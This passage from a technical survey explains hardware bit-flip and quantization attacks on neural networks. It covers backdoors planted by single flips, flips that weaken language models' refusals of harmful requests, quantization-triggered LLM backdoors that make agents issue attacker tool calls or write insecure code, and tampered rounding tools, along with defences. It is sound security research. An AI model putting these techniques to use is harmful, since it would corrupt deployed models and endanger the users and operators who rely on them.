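The best combination is of limited use to an attacker, who can't tell which one it is without the retrained model's weights. The researchers could test every combination on that model, but the attacker would have to make one flip after another in the victim's memory and try the trigger each time.

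The low average is not very reassuring either. In a suitable weight, the other six lower exponent bits are all 1, and flipping any of them makes the weight smaller. If the average includes those attempts, they would lower it even where the original flip still worked. Five epochs at the team's low learning rate may also leave many weights close to their old values.

Li and colleagues conclude that the practical risk remains low, because the attacker needs the model's weights and a program running on the same physical machine. But keeping weights secret protects only operators who train or fine-tune their own models. The vision transformer in the tests, for example, is a public model distributed with PyTorch, a common machine-learning library.

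Qiang Zeng, one of the OneFlip researchers, told SecurityWeek that the team's released code can already automate much of the attack when both conditions hold, and that further research could make it more practical. He said that planting a backdoor without knowing the weights is an open challenge. The attack by Abumandour and colleagues doesn't require knowing the weights, but it aims to reduce the model's accuracy rather than plant a backdoor.

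### BF16, FP16 and scaled formats

OneFlip's experiments cover only FP32, but the arithmetic behind the attack also applies to the 16-bit formats. The explanation below is derived from the format definitions, not from experiments.

BF16 has the same exponent field as FP32, so the same weights are suitable and the same flips move them into the range from 1 to 2. The 0.107 weight from the published example, rounded to BF16, would still become 1.71. The shorter mantissa could matter only for the few weights that rounding moves into or out of a suitable range.

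The same pattern holds in FP16, which has three fewer exponent bits. A value between 1 and 2 has the exponent field 01111, and a weight is suitable if its field differs from that only in one of the lower four bits. The 0.107 weight has the field 01011, and one flip again takes it to 1.71. FP16 has only the upper four of FP32's seven suitable ranges below 1. The other three contain only weights smaller than about 0.00003, so an attacker would lose very few candidates.

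OneFlip should therefore work about as well on unquantized 16-bit classifiers, where the trigger and the rest of the network would behave almost as they do in FP32. Using BF16 instead of FP32 doubles a saboteur's chance of hitting a top exponent bit on a page, but it doesn't similarly help a backdoor attacker, because the last layer has the same number of suitable bits in both formats.

A shared scale usually keeps a flipped weight from going much above the largest weight in its group. This prevents OneFlip's jump to well above all the other weights, but also the destructive jump. In scaled E4M3, flipping the top exponent bit can bring a very small weight close to the tensor's largest. Flipping the bit that is useless for a backdoor in FP32 thus causes the medium-sized change in FP8 that a backdoor requires.

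### One flip in a quantized model

Li, Luo and Zeng, three of the OneFlip researchers, attacked quantized models in a second paper the same year. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* presents SoleFlip, which also plants a backdoor with one flip. They tested it on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), using several kinds of network, including a vision transformer. On average, 98.9% of images with the trigger received the attacker's label, and the loss of clean accuracy rounded to 0.0%.

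Like OneFlip, SoleFlip picks a weight, generates a trigger for it and then flips one bit. According to the supplement to *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip*, the bit has to flip from 0 to 1. The supplement reports 22,918 flippable cells on two machines, the same number as in the OneFlip paper, so the two attacks probably rely on the same memory measurements.

A bit flip can change an INT8 weight enough for a backdoor. Suppose the largest weight in a layer is 1.0, and a neuron's weight for the attacker's class is about 0.16, stored as the code 20. Flipping the bit worth 64 raises the code to 84 and the weight to 0.66. If the neuron's weights for the other classes are around 0.1 or 0.2, it now adds several times as much to the score of the attacker's class as to any other. To add 15 points to that score, the trigger must raise the neuron's output to about 23, compared with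 10 in FP32.

An attacker can use this flip on far more weights than OneFlip's, though each flip gives the target class a smaller advantage over the others. Every INT8 code from 0 to 63 has a 0 in the bit worth 64, and flipping that bit gives a code from 64 to 127. In a layer where few weights exceed half the largest, nearly all the positive weights have such a code, which is about half the layer. In Li and colleagues' FP32 models, only 7% to 15% of the last-layer weights had an exponent suitable for OneFlip. The INT8 estimate is also arithmetic, not a count from the SoleFlip experiments.

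SoleFlip shows that a single bit flip can plant a backdoor in a quantized model, as was already possible in a full-precision one. The average success rates differ by less than a percentage point, though they were measured on partly different datasets. Moving a classifier from FP32 to INT8 therefore gives little protection against one-flip backdoors if the attacker can flip the chosen bit and no others.

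### Stray flips favour backdoors in integer models

Hammering real memory rarely flips only the bit an attacker intends. *ROBBIN* ran OneFlip on three DDR4 modules and counted every flip that hammering produced. On the first module, 7% of memory pages had flippable cells, compared with 37% on the second and 61% on the third.

OneFlip still worked well with a ResNet-20 on the first module. On the second, the network's accuracy on clean images fell from 90% to 78%, and on the third it fell to 64%. VGG-16's accuracy fell on all three modules, from 93% to 75%, 53% and 67% respectively. An operator would notice losses of that size. The average loss of 0.06 points in the original study depends on memory where hardly any other bits flip.

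The same team designed a backdoor attack, also called ROBBIN, that takes the stray flips into account. It starts from the flips that a particular module reliably produces and searches for an arrangement whose combined effect is a backdoor. The attack works on both FP32 and INT8 models, so the two formats can be compared on the same memory. The table gives the results for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and includes Don't Knock (2023), an earlier attack on INT8 models designed to make at most one flip per page.

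| Attack | Weights | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success rate on triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OneFlip | FP32 | 93.3% | 53% to 75% | 70% to 86% |
| ROBBIN | FP32 | 93.3% | above 85% | above 90% |
| Don't Knock | INT8 | 93.6% | 91.8% on average | 63% |
| ROBBIN | INT8 | 93.6% | 91.4% on average | above 90% |

Don't Knock caused between 539 and 3,409 flips in the INT8 model, depending on the module, and accuracy fell by less than two points. In FP32, the stray flips around a single target lowered accuracy by 18 to 41 points. A flip can change an integer weight only by a limited amount, which protects the model from accidental damage but also helps hide an attack.

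On ResNet-20, ROBBIN had similar results in both formats. It reached a success rate of about 90% and reduced clean accuracy from 90–91% to about 85%. The attack on the INT8 version needed flips on only 13 to 16 pages of memory, but the five-point loss in accuracy might still attract attention. A much smaller model probably tolerates unwanted changes less well, whatever its format.

Part of each success rate in this comparison is unrelated to the flips. ROBBIN's trigger is a patch of 10 by 10 pixels in the corner of a 32-by-32 image, about a tenth of the picture. On an unmodified ResNet-20, the patch alone produced the attacker's label for 49% of images in FP32 and 62% in INT8. The flips may therefore have contributed very little to Don't Knock's 63%.

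The team used triggers of the same size and position for all the attacks to make the comparison fair. That probably put OneFlip at a disadvantage, because its own triggers are designed around the chosen neuron and can cover the whole image. Its success rates on real memory might be higher with those triggers. The choice of trigger does not affect the loss of accuracy on clean images, so that result is still valid.

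ROBBIN also worked on a larger INT8 model, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, where 97.7% of triggered images received the attacker's label and clean accuracy fell by 3.9 points. Planting a backdoor this way takes dozens or hundreds of flips, compared with one for SoleFlip, but the attacker doesn't have to hit any particular bit. However, someone must first map the flippable cells of the specific memory module that holds the model.

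### Refusals in language models

Small numbers of chosen flips have also weakened language models' refusals of harmful requests, with no trigger needed. In simulation, Zahran and colleagues compared formats on three models with about three to eight billion parameters, measuring the share of harmful test requests that the model answered harmfully. After 25 flips, this share was 79% to 92% in FP16, 42% to 84% in INT4, 26% to 52% in INT8 and 3% to 17% in FP8. After 150 flips, it was above 70% in both INT8 and INT4, and 1% to 67% in FP8. FP8 was the most resistant format, and INT4 gave much less protection than INT8. Quantizing an already altered FP16 model to eight bits did not undo the damage, and quantizing it to INT4 undid only part of it.

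## The scales, biases and normalization weights that stay in wide formats

A model labelled INT8 or FP4 also stores some numbers, such as scales, biases and normalization weights, in wider formats. There are few of them, but the network uses each one constantly, and a bit flip can move their values outside the narrow range that limits a short code. An attacker who finds the short codes too hard to damage can target these numbers instead.

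### Why some numbers stay wide

A layer that computes in integers multiplies eight-bit weights by eight-bit activations and adds up the products. One product can reach 127 × 127 = 16,129, and a layer may add hundreds of them, so the hardware collects the sum in a 32-bit integer called the accumulator. Most software stores the layer's bias in the accumulator's units, where one unit equals the weight scale times the activation scale, so that the bias can be added to the sum without conversion.

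If the weight scale is 0.005 and the activation scale is 0.02, the bias is stored in units of their product, 0.0001, and a bias of 0.3 has the code 3,000. An eight-bit code in the same units could represent values only up to 0.0127. A coarser scale could fit the bias into eight bits, but the rounding error would then shift every output that includes the bias in the same direction. Abumandour and colleagues give this as one reason for the wide format. TensorFlow Lite stores biases as 32-bit integers in integer-only models, and PyTorch uses either 32-bit integers or FP32.

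With the same numbers, flipping a single bit of a bias can disable a channel. Suppose the layer outputs eight-bit codes that cover −6.35 to 6.35 and clips anything beyond. Flipping the bias bit worth 2¹⁷ shifts the output by 13.1, which is more than the width of the range, so the channel stays at one of its limits whatever the input. Flipping any higher bit has the same effect, so 15 of the bias's 32 bits can disable the channel, and an attacker can use them without knowing the bias's value.

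Language models have few biases or none, but they have normalization weights. A common normalization layer takes the vector x that represents one token and computes

yᵢ = gᵢ × xᵢ / r

where r is the root-mean-square of x and gᵢ is the normalization weight for position i. Each gᵢ multiplies its position for every token the model ever processes. The official Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 files in the GGUF format keep these weights in floating point, however short the codes for the rest of the model are.

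The third group is scales, which software for ordinary processors often stores in FP32, while many accelerators use eight-bit integers. Vasilev points out that an MXFP4 tensor and an NVFP4 tensor can contain the same four-bit codes and still decode to different weights because their scales differ.

### One random flip in each kind of tensor

Abumandour and colleagues compared bit flips in the two parts of a quantized model. They used six small and medium-sized image and speech networks with INT8 weights, and four language models in Q8_0, an eight-bit block format.

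For each tensor in the six networks, researchers ran 200 trials, flipping one random bit in each trial and measuring how much the network's raw output scores changed. The squared change from a flip in the median bias tensor was between 65 and 12,000 times that from a flip in the median weight tensor.

The effect on accuracy was just as uneven. In ResNet18, one random flip lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points when it hit a high-precision tensor and had a median effect of zero when it hit a quantized one. A typical flip in a high-precision tensor also changed 54% of the network's intermediate results by more than a tenth, compared with 1% for a flip in a quantized tensor.

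At least half of the random bit flips in ResNet18's high-precision tensors caused a loss of about 75 points or more. FP32 weights are much safer, since about 1.5% of random flips damaged the FP32 digit classifier that Hong's team tested. The biases are more vulnerable because they are stored as 32-bit integers, where flipping any of the upper bits changes the value greatly, while in an FP32 number only one particular bit has that effect.

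### An attack without the weights

CoarseHammer, the attack that Abumandour and colleagues built on this result, flips random bits within the high-precision tensors. It uses no weights, gradients or sample inputs. The attacker must know the model's architecture, including the shape and number format of each tensor, and must run a program on the same machine. Researchers have previously recovered architectures by observing a running program from outside, and many deployed models use a published architecture.

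The team first assumed that every bit the attacker tries to flip does flip. They ran the attack 1,000 times on each of the ten models, allowing up to 32 flips per run for the image and speech networks and 64 for the language models. They counted a run as successful once accuracy was no better than always giving the most common answer. Between 81.5% and 100% of runs succeeded, depending on the model, and the median successful run needed at most 24 flips.

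Random flips over the whole model did very little damage by comparison. Most models' median accuracy hardly changed, and at most 12.5% of runs reduced a language model to guessing. The exception was DS-CNN, a tiny network that recognizes spoken commands, on which a third of the runs succeeded. Its high-precision tensors hold 9.7% of its parameter bits, so about three of every 32 random flips land in them.

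Knowing which tensors are wide helped an attacker more than knowing the weights. On four of the image and speech networks, the 2019 white-box search of Rakin and colleagues needed 6 to 19 carefully chosen bit flips, while CoarseHammer's median successful run needed two to four random ones. The 2019 search considers only the weights, so it misses the biases, where damage is easiest.

Language models needed more flips than the other networks because their high-precision tensors are in floating point, where most flips do little. If the only harmful bit of an FP32 normalization weight were the top exponent bit, each random flip would have a 1 in 32 chance of hitting one. About 87% of runs would then succeed within 64 flips, and the median successful run would need 18. The measured results are close to this. The median for the hardest language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was 24 flips, and no model's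 success rate was below 81.5%. Normalization weights of 2 or more may explain part of the gap, because flipping their top exponent bit shrinks them. In these tensors, an eight-bit model has the same weakness as one stored entirely in FP32.

The team repeated the attack on models with six-bit and four-bit weights, leaving the high-precision tensors unchanged, and found that the shorter weights did not protect the models.

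| Model | Weights | Accuracy before | Runs that reached guessing level |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet8 | 6 bits | 80.0% | 98.1% |
| ResNet8 | 4 bits | 78.9% | 98.7% |
| ResNet18 | 6 bits | 82.4% | 97.1% |
| ResNet18 | 4 bits | 81.7% | 94.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | about 6 bits | 63% | 96% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | about 4 bits | 62% | 96% |

Retraining gave only partial protection. The team fine-tuned the six image and speech networks for 50 epochs while the attack flipped up to four bits per epoch. Fine-tuning changed up to 40% of the INT8 weights, which would make a list of bits chosen in advance out of date, as it did for most of the backdoors Li and colleagues prepared, but it does not change which tensors are stored in wide formats. Four of the networks fell to guessing level in every run. ResNet18 and ResNet50 partly recovered between flips, but still ended at guessing level in 92% and 44% of their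 runs, respectively.

CoarseHammer doesn't need to flip any particular bit, which also helps it on memory where few cells can flip. In simulated memory with 0.01 flippable bits per million, it succeeded in up to 84% of runs on the most vulnerable model, while three earlier attacks never succeeded on any model. When the aim was only to remove a tenth of the accuracy, one of those three, *DeepHammer*, did better than CoarseHammer in only four of the 24 combinations of model and memory. An attacker who wants modest damage may therefore still prefer to choose bits among the codes.

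### Results on a real server

The team then ran the full attack on the Intel DDR4 server described earlier. The table shows the results with 32 prepared memory pages. The last column gives the average number of bits flipped in the targeted tensors each time the victim loaded its model.

| Model | Task | Accuracy before | Guessing level | Median accuracy after | Flips in targeted tensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
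| ResNet8 | CIFAR-10 | 78.0% | 11.2% | 11.1% | 3.0 |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 95.9% | 11.2% | 10.1% | 13.9 |
| ResNet50 | CIFAR-10 | 96.1% | 11.2% | 13.4% | 10.0 |
| DenseNet121 | CIFAR-10 | 82.2% | 11.2% | 11.5% | 2.5 |
| MobileNetV1 | is a person in the photo? | 85.4% | 50.0% | 50.2% | 5.3 |
| DS-CNN | spoken commands | 92.0% | 9.6% | 9.0% | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MMLU | 60.4% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 129.7 |
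| Gemma-2-2B | MMLU | 56.5% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 124.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | 62.2% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 128.5 |
| Phi-4-Mini | MMLU | 63.3% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 129.7 |

Every model's median accuracy ended within 2.2 points of random guessing, and only ResNet50's was more than 0.3 points above it. Some attempts on each model did less damage than the median.

The language models received about 125 to 130 flips each, five times as many as the hardest one to break needed in the simulation. Their normalization tensors fill whole memory pages, so almost every flip on a targeted page hits one of them. The experiment therefore shows that the attack works on memory this prone to flips, but it gives little evidence about language models on better memory. All four models are also small enough to run from a server's main memory. The largest models run from high-bandwidth memory, where researchers have induced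 flips in a laboratory but not yet on a working accelerator.

The frameworks that Abumandour and colleagues examined load biases and normalization weights into DRAM along with everything else. Some earlier attack papers assumed instead that the accelerator copies these tensors into on-chip memory and keeps them there, where Rowhammer would not be able to reach them.

An earlier version of the work, Abumandour's master's thesis *Resilient Neural Networks at the Edge* (2024), had more mixed results. Abumandour simulated attacks on seven quantized models, six of them quantized with TensorFlow Lite or similar tools for small devices. Five dropped to chance accuracy after a median of 7 to 32 random bit flips in their high-precision tensors, but ResNet-50 did not drop that far with any practical number of flips. In the later study, 89.8% of runs on a ResNet50 succeeded, with a median of 14 flips.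 The two networks were trained differently and quantized with different software, so an operator can't assume that a result for one version of an architecture holds for another. Abumandour also flipped 20 bits in GPT-2, a small language model, and it produced meaningless text in 32 of 50 trials.

### Faults in the scales

A scale can be dangerous even when it is stored in a narrow format. In *One Flip Away from Chaos* (2024), Gongye and Fei studied an AMD accelerator built on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure. The accelerator runs eight-bit networks and stores their scales as small integers. The researchers took a compiled model for recognizing handwritten digits, flipped each of the roughly 47,000 bits in its file one at a time, and ran each altered model on the accelerator with 10,000 test images.

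About a fifth of the flips caused a crash, a frozen system or a serious loss of accuracy. Within the region that holds weights and biases, only 0.33% of flips did. Most of the dangerous bits were in program instructions and file structure, which exist in any format. But some flips in the instructions left the program running normally while giving wrong answers. Gongye and Fei compared compiled copies of the same network with different weights and found that the compiler had written the scales into those instructions.

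The scales convert a layer's 32-bit sums back to eight bits for the next layer. In one example, the hardware divided by a scale of 134, or 10000110 in binary. Flipping the top bit left 6, which made the results 22 times too large, so most were clipped to the lowest or highest code. The entropy of the layer's output fell from 4.9 bits per value to 2.0, and the network's accuracy fell to chance.

Gongye and Fei then tested larger networks in a general software framework instead of on the FPGA. They flipped the top bit of each layer's eight-bit scale, one layer at a time, in ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. More than half of the flips in ResNet-18 and 35% of those in ResNet-50 reduced accuracy to that of random guessing. Flipping the top bit of a single INT8 weight almost never has this effect. Flipping a bit in the scale does more harm because the scale applies to every output of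 the layer.

Other studies also found that faults do more damage in shared values. *From Characterization to Microarchitecture* (2026) simulated faults inside an accelerator for formats in which a block of numbers shares one exponent. Faults in the shared exponent caused much larger deviations than exponent faults in ordinary floating point. When a shared exponent is wrong, all the products in the block are wrong by the same factor, so their errors add up in the sum instead of partly cancelling. *FATCAT* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated faults in the codes and scales of small language models, and found cases where corrupting a scale changed the model's behaviour but corrupting the codes did not. NVFP4's block scales should be less dangerous than most, because a bit flip in one usually can't raise a weight above the largest in its tensor.

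Flipping bits in the scales can also plant a backdoor. *Your Scale Factors are My Weapon* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presented Flip-S, which does this in quantized vision transformers. With 50 flips, all five architectures tested gave the attacker's label to more than 90% of the images with a trigger. Earlier attacks on such models typically stayed below 80%, and needed 8 to 20 times as many flips to match Flip-S. The advantage over attacks on codes has since disappeared, at least in simulation, because SoleFlip plants a backdoor in a quantized vision transformer with one flip.

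The harm from a flipped bit in a scale depends on how many weights share that scale. Ren, Paria and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models*, flipped one selected bit in a four-bit version of Llama-3-8B made with AWQ. The flip changed 70 weights, so it presumably hit a shared number, because a flip in a weight's own code changes only that weight. Perplexity rose by 0.06%, and the model got one more question wrong out of 100. Seventy weights are a tiny part of an eight-billion-parameter model, and many of the bits in a scale change its value only slightly when flipped. A scale for a whole layer is a single point of failure, but a scale for one small block usually isn't, unless the flip hits its top exponent bit.

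### Language models with their 16-bit remnants

CoarseHammer picks bits at random. Guo and colleagues' attack, *SBFA*, uses knowledge of the weights to choose the best bit, and they too found that the wide tensors make an attack easier. They ran *SBFA* on the INT8 codes alone and in a mixed setting, where the attacker may also use the tensors left in floating point. They consider the mixed setting more realistic because all of these numbers are in memory when the model runs.

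In the mixed setting, one flip was enough in all 14 combinations of model and test. Three of the 14 needed more than one flip when the attack could use only the codes.

| Model and test | Flips, codes only | Accuracy after | Flips, mixed | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, SST-2 | 3 | 0% | 1 | 15% |
| Gemma3-12B, MMLU | 5 | 4% | 1 | 0% |
| Gemma3-12B, SST-2 | 7 | 43% | 1 | 0% |

Gemma3-12B shows the largest difference. Its SST-2 counts follow the same pattern as the earlier MMLU counts. No single flip in the codes pushed the model below guessing level, but when the 16-bit tensors were included, flipping any of six bits did, compared with seven in the BF16 original, so quantization barely reduced the number of such bits that the search could find.

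The remnants did not always matter. For Qwen3-1.7B on SST-2, for example, the search found 31 critical bits with or without them. The counts are rough because each test used only 100 questions. The measured accuracy of the same undamaged INT8 model differed by up to ten points between the two settings.

*SBFA* keeps every value within its layer's normal range, so a check that only flags extremely large values would miss these flips in the wide tensors.

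### How often random faults reach these numbers

Hardware faults seldom hit biases or normalization weights. In the four language models that Abumandour and colleagues tested, the Q8_0 tensors hold over 99.96% of the parameter bits, so a random bit flip has less than a 1 in 2,500 chance of landing outside them. If only the top exponent bit matters in the remaining tensors, the chance that a random flip lands there and does harm is less than 1 in 80,000.

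Flips in normalization weights and biases cannot explain why up to 12.5% of the random attacks on a language model succeeded, because 64 flips over the whole model would hit one of these values in fewer than 3% of runs. The most likely cause is the scales, which the study counts as part of the quantized tensors. A Q8_0 block has 32 eight-bit codes and one FP16 scale, so scales make up about 6% of the bits. At that rate, about one run in five would flip the top exponent bit of some scale and multiply 32 weights by 65,536. Even if only half of those flips made the attack succeed, they would account for most of the successes.

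For random faults in a block-quantized language model, the scales are a much bigger weakness than the biases and normalization weights. A flip is about 300 times as likely to hit the top exponent bit of a scale as that of a normalization weight. The model is still safer than it would be in FP16, because only about 1 flip in 270 hits a top exponent bit, compared with 1 in 16 in FP16. However, each such flip in a scale affects a whole block.

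High-precision tensors hold few of a model's bits, so there is also little to protect. Abumandour modified the version of TensorFlow Lite for small devices to keep three copies of every high-precision tensor and take a majority vote each time the model runs. In six image, speech and machine-noise networks, this increased running time by 0.3% on average and model size by at most 8.2%. In a language model with 0.04% of its bits in such tensors, two extra copies would increase model size by less than 0.1%.

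Copying the scales takes more space when blocks are small. Two extra copies would add half a bit per weight in MXFP4 and one bit in NVFP4, enlarging the tensors by 12% and 22%. The tensors would still be far smaller than in BF16, but a checksum would take less space than the copies. Ren and colleagues recommend that integrity checks cover the scales along with the codes. An operator who sets up a check to protect only "the weights" could easily overlook the scales.

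### Rewording the premise about flipped bits

The second premise of the security argument compares floating-point weights with quantized ones. It holds for two individual weights, but deployed model files mix several formats, and the evidence from biases and scales contradicts the premise for whole models in two ways.

A random bit flip is at least as likely to ruin a 32-bit integer bias as an FP32 weight, because the bias has many dangerous bits and the weight has only one. The vulnerability therefore doesn't come from floating point itself. It also depends on more than width, since flipping one bit of an eight-bit scale can disable a network that the same flip in an eight-bit weight would hardly affect.

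A flipped bit tends to do more harm when the storage format lets it change the value by a larger amount and when more of the network depends on that value. In full-precision models, every weight has bits that can cause large changes. In quantized models, only a small share of the stored numbers do, such as the scales, biases and normalization weights kept in wide formats. This greatly reduces the danger from random faults but still leaves many targets for an attacker who can choose which tensor to corrupt. To judge how exposed a model is, an operator has to check the format of each tensor in memory, because a label such as "INT8" or "FP4" describes only the largest tensors.

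## Attacks that quantization opens or leaves unchanged

Weights in memory are only one part of a deployed network's attack surface. Outsiders can also interfere with the file a user downloads, the tool that quantizes it, the code that runs it and the intermediate results a server stores. Some of these attacks work only on people who quantize, which complicates the security argument that a preference for floating point enlarges the attack surface.

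### Backdoors that rounding activates

Rounding gives many different weights the same code. In the earlier INT8 example, where the scale is 0.005, every weight between 0.2925 and 0.2975 becomes the code 59, so quantization removes the difference between 0.2926 and 0.2974. Rounding also moves nearly equal weights further apart when they lie on either side of a rounding boundary. For example, 0.2924 becomes the code 58, which decodes to 0.290, while 0.2926 becomes 59, which decodes to 0.295.

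An attacker who trains a model can use this freedom in millions or billions of weights at once to create a quantization-conditioned backdoor, where the model behaves well until it is quantized. Anyone who tests the published file finds nothing wrong, and the user activates the hidden behaviour by quantizing the model, often without needing a trigger in the input. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) proved in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* that two models that behave differently can round to the same quantized model. Tests of the unquantized file therefore can't guarantee how the quantized version will behave.

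Researchers first planted these backdoors in image classifiers. Egashira, Vero and colleagues extended them to language models in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024). They trained a model to misbehave, then trained the misbehaviour out of the unquantized weights while ensuring that each weight still rounded to the same quantized value. Before quantization, their altered version of StarCoder-3b, a programming model, wrote secure code in 82.6% of tests, compared with 70.5% for the original. A careful user might therefore have preferred the altered version, but its eight-bit copy wrote secure code in only 2.8% of tests.

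The attack had a larger effect on Phi-2 than on StarCoder-1b. Phi-2 has more large weights, which raise the scales and make the ranges almost twice as wide, so the attacker can change the weights more.

The 2024 method works only on formats that take each scale directly from the largest weight. The popular GGUF "k-quant" formats search for the scale that gives the smallest rounding error, so an attacker can't calculate the exact ranges. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) found that approximate ranges were enough for an attack. One altered Llama-3.1-8B wrote secure code in every test before quantization, but in only 11% to 44% of tests afterward, across nine GGUF formats with two to six bits.

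The table gives results from these two studies and two from 2026. The agent results show how often inputs containing the trigger produced the attacker's action, in the most vulnerable format for each model and task.

| Attack and model | Unwanted behaviour | Before quantization | After quantization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egashira and colleagues, 2024: StarCoder-3b | writes insecure code | 17.4% | 97.2% (eight bits) |
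| Egashira and colleagues, 2024: Gemma-2b | advertises a fast-food chain | 0.1% | 74.7% (four bits) |
| Egashira and colleagues, 2025: Llama-3.1-8B | writes insecure code | 0% | 81.0% (six bits) |
| Egashira and colleagues, 2025: Qwen2.5-3B | answers harmful requests | 8.0% | 93.7% (four bits) |
| Dardini and colleagues: translation models | swaps "friend" and "enemy" | 0% | up to 85.0% |
| Liu and Yan (2026), in *AGENTQ*: agents | makes the attacker's tool call | 0% | 76% to 100% |

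The translation figure comes from synthetic military messages, which may be easier to corrupt than real ones. The agent result is more worrying, because software carries out an agent's tool calls without anyone reading them first. Liu and Yan served the same file in FP16 and in the four-bit format NF4. The FP16 copy behaved normally, while the NF4 copy made the attacker's call in every test.

Attacks have also become stronger and now work on more formats. In tests reported in *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026), the 2024 method made a quantized Gemma-2-2B advertise the chain in 38% of answers, averaged over three formats. A newer method, from *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026), raised this to 99%.

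Calibrated formats such as GPTQ had offered partial protection. The GGUF attack could make a GPTQ model write insecure code but could hardly make it advertise. *Widening the Gap*, also from 2026, presents an attack on more sophisticated formats. It plants outliers that force other weights in their groups to round to zero, as the weight of 8.0 did in the earlier example of quantization error. Across the eight configurations where the attack worked, Seo and colleagues measured an average success rate of 0% in BF16 and 68% after quantization.

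These attackers only need a user to download their model and quantize it. The attack works without faulty memory or access to the victim's machine, and one upload can reach thousands of users. The danger is smaller for someone who uses a quantized release, such as DeepSeek-V4, from a trusted developer.

A malicious publisher could also release a model with an ordinary backdoor, which works in any format. Making the backdoor conditional on quantization only helps it pass tests of the unquantized file. Testing the quantized model would quickly reveal constant advertising, but it could miss a backdoor that also needs a trigger, as in the agent attack. Automatic detectors may not help much either. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) points out that researchers have evaluated most backdoor defences only on FP32 models.

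### Changing how the weights round

In *Nearest is Not Dearest* (2024), Li, Cai and colleagues presented EFRAP, a defence that quantizes weights without always rounding them to the nearest code. They traced the backdoors in image classifiers to errors from nearest rounding and found that the largest errors matter most.

Rounding errors are largest for weights about halfway between two codes. With a scale of 0.005, a weight of 0.2926 is 58.52 steps from zero. Rounding it up to 59 gives an error of 0.48 steps, and rounding it down to 58 gives an error of 0.52. Rounding down adds only 0.04 steps of error, but it breaks the pattern the attacker prepared.

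In an attacked ResNet-18, reversing the 10% of roundings with the largest errors reduced the attack success rate on triggered images to nearly zero. At four bits, where each step is much larger, this could badly damage accuracy on clean images. EFRAP therefore reverses roundings with large errors only to the extent that each layer's output stays close to the original on a small set of unlabelled images. Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, object that EFRAP is closely tied to specific quantization mechanisms.

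A simpler defence adds random noise to the weights before quantization, which pushes some of them across rounding boundaries. The right amount of noise raised the share of secure code from the eight-bit Phi-2 from 18.5% to 97.5% without hurting the model's programming score, but ten times as much noise ruined that score. The best level differs between models, so an operator has to find it by experiment.

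In tests by Seo and colleagues, noise lowered the average success rate of attacks that plant outliers only from 68% to 59%. Their defence, ReQOR, compares each layer's output before and after quantization on harmless prompts and adds a correction where the two differ most. A small correction, using about 3% more memory, reduced the rate to 7%, and a much larger one reduced it to 0.3%. They did not test ReQOR against an attacker who designs the backdoor to stay hidden on harmless prompts. The correction also adds stored numbers that a bit-flip attacker could target.

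### A tampered quantization tool

A malicious quantization tool can add a backdoor to a clean model. In *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) presented QURA, an attack that alters only the tool's rounding code. The altered tool chooses whether to round each weight up or down so that many small errors add up to a backdoor. EFRAP also chooses rounding directions, but does so to defend against backdoors.

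On the image classifier VGG-16, every image with the trigger received the attacker's label, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 0.8%. The attacker never sees the weights or the training data, because the altered tool runs on the victim's computer or at a quantization service. Eight-bit models are harder to attack than four-bit ones because each rounding choice changes a weight by less. *LLMQuA*, a later paper by the same group (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), extends the approach to language models.

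Defences that repair the model before quantization don't help if the quantization tool is malicious. An operator could quantize the model again with a trusted tool and compare the codes, but this works well only for plain nearest rounding. Calibrated methods such as GPTQ round some weights to a value other than the nearest, so a mismatch is only weak evidence of tampering.

An operator who keeps the model in floating point avoids this attack but still has to trust the training and serving software. Quantizing the model means trusting the quantization program as well.

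### Faults in the code that runs the model

A model needs a program as well as weights, and both are in memory. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* examines image networks that a compiler has turned into stand-alone programs. The researchers flipped bits in the machine code and called a bit vulnerable if flipping it alone reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing without crashing the program. Across 16 programs, they found an average of 16,599 vulnerable bits per program. For example, a flip might make a loop stop after its first step, so that the network ignores most of its input.

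The table compares three networks trained on CIFAR-10, each in a floating-point and a quantized version. The percentages are shares of the program's code.

| Network | Vulnerable bits, floating point | Vulnerable bits, quantized |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 8,091 (2.6%) | 15,846 (2.2%) |
| GoogLeNet | 23,136 (2.6%) | 11,588 (0.8%) |
| DenseNet121 | 35,109 (2.7%) | 13,944 (0.5%) |

Quantization lowered the share of vulnerable bits in all three networks. But the quantized programs are larger, and the one for ResNet50 has almost twice as many vulnerable bits as the floating-point version. Each quantized program still has thousands of vulnerable bits, and an attacker needs only one that lines up with a flippable memory cell.

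The attacker doesn't need the weights either. Programs with the same network structure share many vulnerable bits, so the researchers could find them in copies they had trained on random noise. On real DDR4 memory, the attack took 1.4 flips on average and succeeded with the first flip 71% of the time. This attack removes much of the protection that quantization gives against chosen flips. Random faults are much less likely to hit the code, because it is tiny compared with the weights. ResNet50's quantized program has 0.7 million bits of code and 188 million bits of weights (23.5 million weights at eight bits each).

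Language-model servers often use just-in-time compilation, which compiles code while the server runs. The processor's main memory holds the control code that chooses a compiled version of the model and sends the work to the GPU. In *JITterFlip*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (August 2026) showed that one Rowhammer bit flip in this control code can disrupt a model running on the GPU. They tested four models, and the attacker did not need to know the models' structure or weights.

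Some bit flips made the model output gibberish. Others switched the computation to a valid but slower path, so the model gave exactly the same answer but took 97 to 125 times as long. Checking the weights or the answers would not detect this slowdown.

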